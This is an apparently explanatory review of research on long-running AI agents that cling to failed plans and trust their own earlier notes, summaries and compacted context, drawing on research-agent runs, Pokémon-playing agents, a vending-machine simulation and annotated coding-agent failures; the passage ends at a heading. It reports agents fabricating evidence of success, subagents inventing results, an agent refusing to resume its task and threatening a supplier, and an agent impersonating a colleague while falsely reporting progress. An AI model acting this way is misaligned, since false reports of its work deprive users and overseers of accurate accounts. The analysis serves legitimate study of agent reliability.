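# Why Long-Running AI Agents Persist with Failed Plans and Trust Their Own Earlier Work

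## What a long-running agent carries forward from its own work

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again, until it stops or runs out of budget. People use agents to write software, search the web and operate office systems, and a single request can keep one working for hours. These long runs have revealed a fault that is often harder to see in shorter ones. The agent settles early on a plan or explanation and continues with it despite contrary evidence, and later it treats its own notes and summaries as established fact. Most research on this fault dates from 2025 and 2026, but an earlier paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), reported related behaviour in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models often gave a wrong answer and then supported it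 with further false claims, many of which they could separately recognise as false.

How long an early mistake lasts depends a good deal on what the model reads before each action, and much of that is its own writing.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The rest of an agent is the scaffold, or harness, a program around the model that supplies tools and controls what the model reads and when it is interrupted. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the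 model again.

The scaffold adds the model's own contribution too, both its reasoning and the tool request. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can then reuse earlier computation. Even when a setting changes in the middle of a run, Codex prefers to append a message about the change and leave the earlier message alone. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the same process as a formula. If *I*ₜ is what the agent holds at step *t*, *R*ₜ the model's response and *E*ₜ the output of the tools, then

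*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*R*ₜ} ∪ *E*ₜ.

An agent keeps everything in its context until it runs short of space. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents work this way. When the agent corrects a mistake, the mistake stays in the context alongside the correction, so it can still cause self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate caused by seeing its own earlier errors.

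A step is one turn of the loop, consisting of the model's reasoning, one action and the result. A trajectory is the full record of the steps. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses its next action. The work moves from request to plan, action, result, interpretation and next action. Interpretation is what the model writes after a result arrives, and it stays in the context beside that result. The software has no separate stage for it. Labels in the prompt show which text came from a tool and which from the model, but not whether the model read the tool's output correctly.

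### An invented task in ten steps

Suppose a user writes to a coding agent: "Since Monday the sales report has counted some orders twice. Find the cause and fix it." An import job caused the problem by loading one file of orders twice, so the database has two copies of each order in that file. The agent instead suspects a fault in a join, the part of a database query that combines two tables.

| Step | What the agent writes | What it does | What the environment returns |
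|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: the query probably joins two tables wrongly; find the join, correct it, run the tests | Lists the project's files | File names |
| 2 | The report's query should be in one of these files | Opens the file | The text of the query |
| 3 | Monday's orders will show the problem | Runs the query for Monday | 212 rows; nine order numbers appear twice, with two different import times |
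| 4 | As expected, the join duplicates rows | Rewrites the join | Confirmation of the edit |
| 5 | The fix needs a test | Runs the tests | The total is still too high |
| 6 | There must be another faulty join | Searches for joins | Three more joins |
| 7 | One of these looks wrong as well | Rewrites it | Confirmation of the edit |
| 8 | Summary in place of steps 1 to 7: cause is faulty joins (confirmed); two fixed, two left | Runs the tests | The total is still too high |
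| 9 | Progress is worth saving | Writes to a notes file that the duplicates come from the joins | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 10 | Two joins left | Rewrites the third join | Confirmation of the edit |

The user wrote two sentences. The environment provided file names, a query, some rows and two failed tests, none of which shows a cause. Every statement that the joins are the cause is self-generated context, meaning text the agent wrote itself. By step 10, the context still contains the word "confirmed" but no longer contains the import times, the only direct clue to the real cause.

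### Four kinds of text, and the files

The plan is the first judgment an agent carries into later steps, and the agent makes it when it knows least about the task. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its plan, but the model may still not revise it in time. Anthropic's account of a harness for building whole applications describes a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The engineer who built it told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, out of concern that an error there would carry through to everything built afterwards. The account gives no measurement of how often such errors spread.

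An agent's interpretation of a tool result can stay in its context after the result itself is gone. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes tool-result clearing. Once the context passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one), the system replaces old tool output with a short placeholder. It keeps the three most recent tool uses, the record of each earlier call and all of the model's reasoning. The guide rates this among the safest ways to save space, since the agent can always call the tool again. However, the agent will do that only if something prompts it to look. In the sales report task, clearing would delete the rows with their import times but keep the sentence in which the agent misread them.

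Compaction replaces older context with a shorter summary so that a run can continue within the model's context window, the limit on how much it can read in one call. When a Codex run crosses a set threshold, the scaffold sends the whole history to the model with a request for a summary, which then replaces the history. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that the model no longer receives any detail the summary omits, and that the next compaction cannot restore this detail because it works from the earlier summary.

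A scaffold could avoid this by summarising the full record afresh each time, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that for Claude Fable 5, condensing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every query. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a compromise in which a complete log of the session stays outside the context window and the model can fetch parts of it. The agent can use the log to recover lost information, but if it sees "confirmed" in its summary, it may have no reason to open the log.

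Persistent notes are text that an agent saves outside its context and reads again later, perhaps in a new session. He's guide argues for them with the example of a research agent: if one session has established which vertebrate has the shortest life, the next should build on that finding instead of rediscovering it. But notes can also carry wrong findings into later sessions. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, lists what a coding agent can leave for its successors: a progress file, a code repository, a setup script, and a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. These flags are so terse that an agent reading one sees the result but not the evidence for it.

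The fifth channel is the changed environment itself, rather than a description of the agent's work. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term environmental persistence for a world that stays changed when it is out of the agent's view. These changes survive both compaction and a clean reset, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a handoff document. After step 10 of the invented task, the project contains three joins that the agent rewrote based on a guess. A later agent that opens the file will receive them as tool output, in the same form as code that a human programmer wrote and tested.

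### Useful persistence, over-persistence and a belief with no reason for doubt

Agents still need persistence, because long tasks involve failed commands and wrong turns, and an agent that stopped at each one would finish very little. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, counted 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent had declared the task finished with required work still open, while only 219 reached the action limit. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to wrap up tasks early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5.

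Useful persistence means continuing through difficulty while the approach can still succeed. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) give an example in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger agent's runs, and varied only how much of each run it learned from, between roughly 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. One test task was to modernise an old Fortran build that has to fail before anyone can repair it. The model trained on the shortest excerpts solved the task in two of eight attempts, and the model trained on the longest solved it in seven.

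Over-persistence is continuing an approach after the agent's own observations are enough to show that it cannot succeed. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a small, clear example in which a search agent with its full history in context often kept opening web pages that it had already recognised as irrelevant.

An agent that holds a wrong belief it has no reason to doubt, such as a setting's wrong name taken from the only manual available, is mistaken but not stubborn. A mistake can turn into stubbornness during a run. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a search agent that had to identify a band through a chain of clues. On turn 5 it identified the company in the puzzle as Coca-Cola, but the correct answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. It then inferred the wrong city and the wrong band, searched for more than thirty turns for a song that does not exist, and gave up on turn 47. The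 error on turn 5 may have been an ordinary mistake. Thirty failed searches gave the agent reason to recheck the company, though it is hard to say on which turn that reason became sufficient.

The sales report task shows the opposite change. Two import times for one order show that the database itself holds duplicates, which no change to a join will remove, so steps 4 to 7 are over-persistence. After the compaction at step 8, the model can no longer read the import times. It is still ignoring its own evidence if we judge it by the whole trajectory, but the only evidence left in its context against the earlier diagnosis is a failing test, alongside a summary in which the cause is listed as confirmed.

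A score for the final outcome cannot distinguish between different kinds of failure. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, passes a run only if the final state of the machine satisfies the tests. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that such scoring leaves the agent's behaviour during the run unexamined. An agent gets a zero whether it worked sensibly on a hard problem until its budget ran out, repeated a hopeless repair forty times, or was misled by a false manual. The score also doesn't show when the run became unrecoverable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which estimates an agent's chance of success from successive points of a run, found that every failure it studied became unrecoverable before the agent stopped.

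Totals over many tasks can also hide changes in behaviour. When Dang and colleagues lengthened the training excerpts from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts went from 111 to 110, but eleven tasks improved, thirteen got worse and ten stayed level. The gains were mostly on tasks that need long recovery. Successful runs grew from 10.8 steps to 12.7 on average, and in one failed run on a web-scraping task the agent repeated the same wrong diagnosis over several steps. They interpret this as a shift towards over-persistence, which is plausible, though longer runs alone would not prove it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that long runs by coding agents can be associated with either success or failure, depending on whether the comparison controls for the agent or for the difficulty of the task.

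A high completion rate doesn't show that an agent will stop when it should, because a benchmark made up only of solvable tasks doesn't test for this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, where one task called for action and the other for holding back. On average, the models got 80.6% of the first kind right and 59.1% of the second.

### Three candidate explanations

One explanation for over-persistence is that a model gives a statement extra weight because the statement is its own. If so, the model should give the same statement less weight when it is attributed to someone else. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested this on moral questions by presenting models with a position they had not preferred and varying who was said to hold it. Models adopted the position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment than when it presented it as another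 AI's. Attributing it to the user had an intermediate effect. These differences were much weaker in the five newer models, so they may not apply to current agents. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge work more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn, but that merely telling them they wrote it makes little difference.

Another explanation is that the model may fail to check any work that is already present, whoever did it. A colleague's wrong note would then do as much damage as the agent's own. Anthropic's account of its application harness contains some evidence for both explanations. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre output, but a separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous towards work by a language model. In early runs the evaluator found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, which looks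 like poor checking. However, the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, as we would expect if agents defer to their own work. These are one engineer's observations from reading logs, without counts.

The remaining explanation is that training rewards completion. The agent would then continue because its developers taught it to finish, regardless of who did the earlier work. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) says developers deliberately make models persistent through prompts and training on long tasks. It cites an OpenAI guide that tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and attributes a gain of close to 20% on an internal test of software repair to a set of reminders that includes this one. The results of Dang and colleagues fit this explanation,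 since a change in training data alone moved the model from giving up early to carrying on too long, but they concern one small model that learned by imitation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Similarly, if a benchmark gives no credit for a justified "this cannot be done", an agent has a better chance of scoring if it tries again.

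All three explanations could hold in a single run. An agent might not check "confirmed" because it wrote the word itself, because it doesn't check anything in its context, or because rereading old database rows doesn't advance the task. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary one factor and hold the others constant. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) varies the agent's history by giving it either a prewritten record of dead-end searches, presented as its own, or a neutral record with the same structure and nearly the same length.

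## Reports from long runs: games, a simulated business and research projects

Some researchers and developers have let agents run for days and read the logs afterwards. Their reports lack experimental controls, but they show how an early decision or mistake affects hundreds of later steps, and how the agent responds as evidence against it builds up.

### Six days on an unpublished research question

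The most detailed of these reports comes from CRUX, a project that sets agents long, open-ended tasks and studies a few runs closely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on the central questions of two machine-learning papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Each paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's manuscript as they would a conference submission, though they knew that an AI had written it. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

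Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different providers. Each had $3,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to the model, plus credits for graphics processors and full web access. The deadline was 120 hours, which the team later extended to 144 hours, or six days. The agents could start subagents, which are separate agents that each start with a clean context. One subagent served as a referee that saw only the finished PDF and a review form.

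One question was whether a language model's "personas" can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, which can classify the rows of a table when given labelled examples, without retraining. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when TabPFN's accuracy drops on new, unlabelled data.

The reviewers gave the personas manuscript 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN manuscript 1 ("Strong Reject"). The trouble was in how the agents chose what to work on, not in their engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past every obstacle in their environment except one bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but this did not happen.

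Agents had committed too early in pilot runs, so the team barred them from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The rule made little difference. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

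Kirgis and colleagues explain how this happened. Each agent began with its boldest hypothesis and tested it on a small dataset, often synthetic or picked by hand. Such a test can easily miss a real effect, but the agent treated a failed test as a refutation and moved on to a less ambitious hypothesis, so the process tended to end with its weakest idea. The agents gave up hypotheses too readily and never reconsidered those decisions.

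The TabPFN agent went furthest. When its detectors failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper presenting this as a negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper and reviewed the agent's manuscript, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". But he also wrote that, in his experience, those particular signals do not work. The agent was probably right to drop each of them and wrong about what their failure proved. Now that its goal was to show that such a detector was impossible, another failure would support the paper, so it was no longer a reason to resume the search.

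Across fifteen rounds of revision, the referee subagent never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely had one start again from the original question without the failed history. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. During the extra day, the personas agent tried a new method in a nine-hour test on three processors, but the method failed and the agent stopped there.

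Whether this counts as over-persistence depends on how informative the reviews were. They gave the agents good reason to doubt their approach, but not proof that revision would fail. Most of the referee's verdicts were "Weak Reject", which suggests a paper near the acceptance threshold, whereas the human reviewers put both papers well below it. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the results cannot show whether the referee recognises good work or rejects everything.

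The logs also contain some evidence on the candidate explanations. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. So it could check existing work when instructed to. The agent also readily believed a favourable outside reviewer over its own referee. This is hard to explain by who wrote the review, though the manuscript under review was always the agent's own.

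Pressure to finish is harder to rule out. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the task required a paper and did not let the agent abstain, which may have led it to write up a negative result. Doing so is a sensible last resort for an agent that must submit something. But the requirement is a weaker explanation for why the agent settled on a negative result so early, when it had days left to try something else.

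The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. An outer loop restarted the agent if it stopped early and passed it a fresh review. The agent again ran experiments that were too small, made no novel contribution and reported a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the run reproduced nearly all the failures of the first two. It seems to differ on early commitment, though, because this agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and began to scale one up only when most of its money was gone. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also found and used a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

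The OpenClaw bug accidentally provided a small test of fresh starts. It crashed the session fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. After each crash, the team's patch reset the session and pointed the agent back to its project files, so the agent lost its accumulated context but kept its own account of the project. Neither agent used these resets to rethink its approach. The team doubts that the resets affected the results, because the two runs ended equally badly despite very different numbers of resets.

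A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did no better at the related task of fixing the scaffold. After the pilot runs, the team gave it the logs and asked for changes that would prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the underlying problems. The team could not test Fable 5 on the research tasks themselves because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

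To see where the effort goes in such a run, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, used a language model to label each of the main agent's 580 outputs in a CRUX run on the TabPFN question. (They give the agent's model as Claude Opus 4.7, although the CRUX paper lists only Opus 4.8 for its OpenClaw runs.) Two outputs were labelled "hypothesising" and 56 "reflecting". Reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens of new work, and thinking up solutions took about 22,000. The agent went back and forth between drafting and review, but it had not gone through a similar cycle of proposing and comparing ideas earlier in the run.

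The labels may undercount ideas, because each output could have only one label, and the labelling model may have classed some outputs that contained an idea as reflection. Pilditch and colleagues also point out that the pattern could come from the agent's preference for tractable work, from a scaffold that supports research poorly, or from reasoning that the log does not record. The run included eight compactions, and a new phase of work began within ten tool calls of four of them. That is too few cases to show whether losing context helps an agent change course.

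### Pokémon and the corrupted goal list

A video game has fixed rules, so an observer can tell for certain when a goal is impossible, whereas in research it is rarely clear that an approach has failed. In March 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. Google described the project in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

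In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes, the guard wants a special item called Tea, which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini had evidently learned about the remakes in training. It concluded several times that it needed the Tea, and it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

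The scaffold could preserve such a mistake in both the agent's goals and its summaries. The agent kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with various lesser ones. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the record of its recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the scaffold compressed the summaries again. The scaffold then put the goals and summaries into the context for later turns. Once a false item was in the goal list, each new decision started from it, and the summaries of those decisions repeated it. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and says it could take a very long time to undo. In one case the agent proposed walking into a house and out again in the hope that a guard might move.

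A second copy of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns to criticise the agent's play and point out hallucinations. Google's report lists this critic among the sources of the fixations. This is evidence that authorship isn't the whole explanation, because the critic had not played the moves it was judging. But the critic was the same model and read the same poisoned goals and summaries, so it may well have shared the false memory of the Tea.

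For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several such errors, though it may also have deprived the agent of some useful knowledge. The instruction addressed the source of the false belief but did not change how the agent kept following a false goal once it was written down.

Persistence also helped this agent. On one stretch of road it got stuck on a square that it could not leave by walking, because the scaffold sent button presses too slowly. It tried to escape for four hours before it thought of using a move that flies the player to another town. Until then, the log would have looked much like the log of the search for the Tea, but here a way out existed and the agent kept varying what it tried.

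Google also reported that the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, but called this observation anecdotal. The agent still finished the game, in 813 hours on the first run and 406.5 on the second. The halving is hard to interpret because Zhang changed the scaffold throughout the first run, and the second used a slightly later version of the model.

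Later models have gone further. Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red*, and Claude Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone. So an agent's early fixations need not stop it from finishing a very long game. Whether the newer models fixate less is a separate question, and several differences between the scaffolds get in the way of an answer:

- Zhang's scaffold read the game's memory, kept a map of explored squares and supplied a tool for planning routes. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* observes that the scaffolds built for other models give significantly more help than the one Claude used.
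- Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one turn than its predecessors. In the discussion of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a reader argued that this makes step counts much less comparable, and that a count of button presses might not show the same improvement.
- For Fable 5, Anthropic released no scaffold code, step count or number of attempts, as a blogger complained in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*.

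The same blogger credits half of Fable 5's fluency in *FireRed* to walkthroughs it had memorised. According to *The Brave Wanderer*, the model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game revealed it. Gemini went looking for the Tea out of the same habit, but the item Fable 5 remembered existed. A successful run on a famous game is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave if its memory were wrong.

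*SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures progress in frames of game time, which avoids the problem of counting turns. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, about four times the human record, while Grok 4.6 took nearly twelve times as long as the record. Like other outcome scores, a frame count does not show how the agents lost time.

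### A delivery that had not arrived

In the Pokémon case, the false belief came from training. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes agents that went wrong by misreading a message they had received. The agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. They ordered stock by email, and a subagent filled the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

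The failures usually began on the delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation. That morning, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the subagent to restock the machine, and the subagent reported that the items were missing. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again. Instead, it looked for an explanation that fitted its belief that the delivery had already come.

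Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It had checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and did not look again. While the goods sat in storage, it emailed the supplier every day with legal threats, and the deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same mistake about a delivery and also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. The fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but by then the agent was interpreting everything on the assumption that it had closed. It refused for hundreds of messages as the scaffold kept sending a reminder to continue the mission. The agent was persisting in a belief, and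 a drive to complete the task does not explain this, since it had abandoned the task.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after announcing early on that its business had failed and doing nothing useful for several hundred messages. It reread an old email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to restock. It concluded that the goods had arrived after all, had the machine filled and made some sales. No new event prompted the recovery, and the evidence had been in its inbox for some time.

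Running out of context does not look like the general cause of the agents losing track. Their context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, though they could save notes elsewhere. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of just 0.17 between the average day each model stopped selling and the day its context became full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Stale notes do not look like the general cause either, because Sonnet wrote itself a long summary each day and never read one back. This leaves open how notes affect agents that do read them.

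Sonnet could break down in one run and do well in another with the same scaffold. It averaged a final worth of $2,218, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, and in its best run it tracked stock and noticed that sales rose at weekends. All the models in this test are now old. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which according to *AutoVend* (2026) covers a simulated year and has an Arena version in which several agents compete. Both are harder tests of running a business, but, as in the original test, the final balance does not show whether an agent still misreads deliveries.

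### What a handful of runs can establish

These cases show that over-persistence happens outside artificial tests and can take quite different forms, from a polite series of revisions to a quarrel with a supplier over goods already in storage. They cannot establish how common it is, because CRUX drew on five runs, including its pilots, and Google's report on Pokémon describes mainly two. Developers and researchers are also more likely to write about memorable runs. Estimating frequency requires a large set of failed runs, included whether or not they are memorable and labelled by the same rules.

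The cause is also hard to determine from a log. The CRUX collaborators had the full record and still disagreed about whether it showed poor creativity, short-sightedness or an inability to let go of an idea. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, a view that could affect what they noticed. In the TabPFN run, the agent had written the failed plan itself, had not tested its premise properly and had to hand in a paper. Repeating the run but letting the agent report that it had no answer would test only the effect of having to hand in a paper.

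## What annotated failures of coding and web agents show

Zhao and colleagues assembled a set of labelled runs from Terminal-Bench, covering seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder and Devstral 2), each in three scaffolds, on the same 89 tasks. The set contains 1,794 complete runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and 1,184 of them failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels. Two people then read each failed run in full, checked the evidence and settled every label themselves. Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for timing. These figures may be inflated because both people started from the same draft. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Most of those runs seem to reflect infrastructure faults, but the exclusion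 would also remove any agent that repeated itself until the time limit, so the set may understate persistence.

### When a run goes wrong and when it shows

The annotators marked up to three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the one they judged, in hindsight, to have caused the failure, and it may not be the agent's first error. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no recovery from the decisive error. They also marked the first visible sign of the error, such as an error message that exposes it, which can come before or after lock-in.

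Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in, meaning they could no longer recover, by about step 12. The median first sign of trouble came at about step 16, and the median run continued to step 27. The typical gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, but a minority of runs with long gaps makes the overall timing of lock-in later. In 39% of the runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

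Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an early error stayed hidden. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 took this as success, but it was still in the folder where it had started. A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so GPT-5 could have checked where it was only with another command, such as the one-word command that prints the current folder. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and began on the site. It wrote every page in the wrong place and got no error message until step 23, when git reported that the folder was "not a git repository".

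The annotators put the decisive error at step 2 and lock-in at step 6. Yet steps 7 to 22 are not over-persistence, because the agent had seen nothing that contradicted its belief. It's also unclear why the run was beyond repair at step 6, or even at step 23, when moving the finished pages into the real repository would probably have taken a few commands. Lock-in here means that this agent did not recover after step 6, though another agent might have.

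### "sudo: not found"

In another run, the contrary evidence was available almost from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory, /srv/shared, with particular access rules. It began its first command with `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights. The shell returned the error "sudo: not found", which means the program is not installed. The agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges.

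At step 2 it ran two commands, joined so that the second would start only if the first succeeded. The first created the directory without `sudo`, and the second used `sudo` to add a group of users. The same message came back. It could only have come from the second command, so the first must have worked. But the agent concluded that it had no permission to create /srv/shared and switched to a temporary directory. There it used the same pair of commands, got the same message, and decided that it was blocked again.

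The agent finally created the directory inside its home folder and set the group, owner and access rules. Its final check listed the owner as root, the administrator account, so the agent had apparently had full rights all along. Every step after the second was a reasonable response to a permission problem that did not exist, and the agent treated each new "not found" as confirmation of that problem.

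### What starts a failure

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. They classified 57.9% as epistemic, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information it could have used. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and the remaining 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment. The epistemic share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

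The most common cause was a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or environment, at 30.7%. The next most common epistemic cause was neglecting a stated requirement, at 14.9%. Misreading a tool's output accounted for only 4.4%, and continuing despite contrary evidence for 4.1%. By these figures, ignoring evidence seldom starts a failure. But the boundaries between these causes are loose. Zhao and colleagues count the `sudo` run as a false premise, although the agent got that premise by misreading an error message, so the 4.4% may be too low.

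Two other studies also find that agents mostly go wrong in what they infer from what they have seen. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) attributes 57.1% of critical errors on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, to reasoning, and describes the main fault as inference from context the agent had already observed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in teams of agents to their earliest origin. In 37 of 88 runs, that origin came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on.

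### What agents do after lock-in

In Zhao and colleagues' study, only 18% of agents stopped soon after lock-in. The table shows what each agent mostly did after that. "Wasted steps" are all the steps after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
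| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

An agent that repairs the wrong problem has noticed that something is wrong. It tries one plausible fix after another without changing its diagnosis, like the agent in the invented sales report task that kept rewriting joins. This wastes more steps than plain repetition does. Not all of the wasted steps are over-persistence, though, because they include those in which GPT-5 wrote pages in the wrong folder.

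Fabrication appeared in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in. A false claim of success and an admission of failure both score zero on the benchmark, so the agents could not raise their scores by making the false claim. A habit of reporting completion, learned in training, might explain the fabrication, but the labels are not enough to confirm that.

The successful runs differed from the failed ones in how the agent responded to warnings. In 92% of the successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in both groups, appearing in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Making mistakes did not separate the groups either, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error.

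That contrast probably exaggerates how much more attentive the successful agents were. A successful run has no lock-in, so its agent can respond at any point, whereas in many failed runs the first sign came after lock-in, too late to count. A response that works also turns a run into a success. Successful repairs were shorter, with a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest capping repair attempts, but the longer repairs may have involved harder faults.

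Wang and colleagues looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents that mostly answered research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of the 68. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

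The teams responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the fault. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused a loop, so the loop came back in another form. Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with a run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

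These runs make it less likely that authorship alone explains why agents trust earlier work. An agent's teammates had not written its false statements, but a teammate flagged a deviation in only three runs. The teammates received those statements as messages from a colleague, which may have made the statements seem reliable. The labels may also be unreliable, because Claude produced them and nobody has measured its agreement with human annotators.

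### How much the labels owe to hindsight

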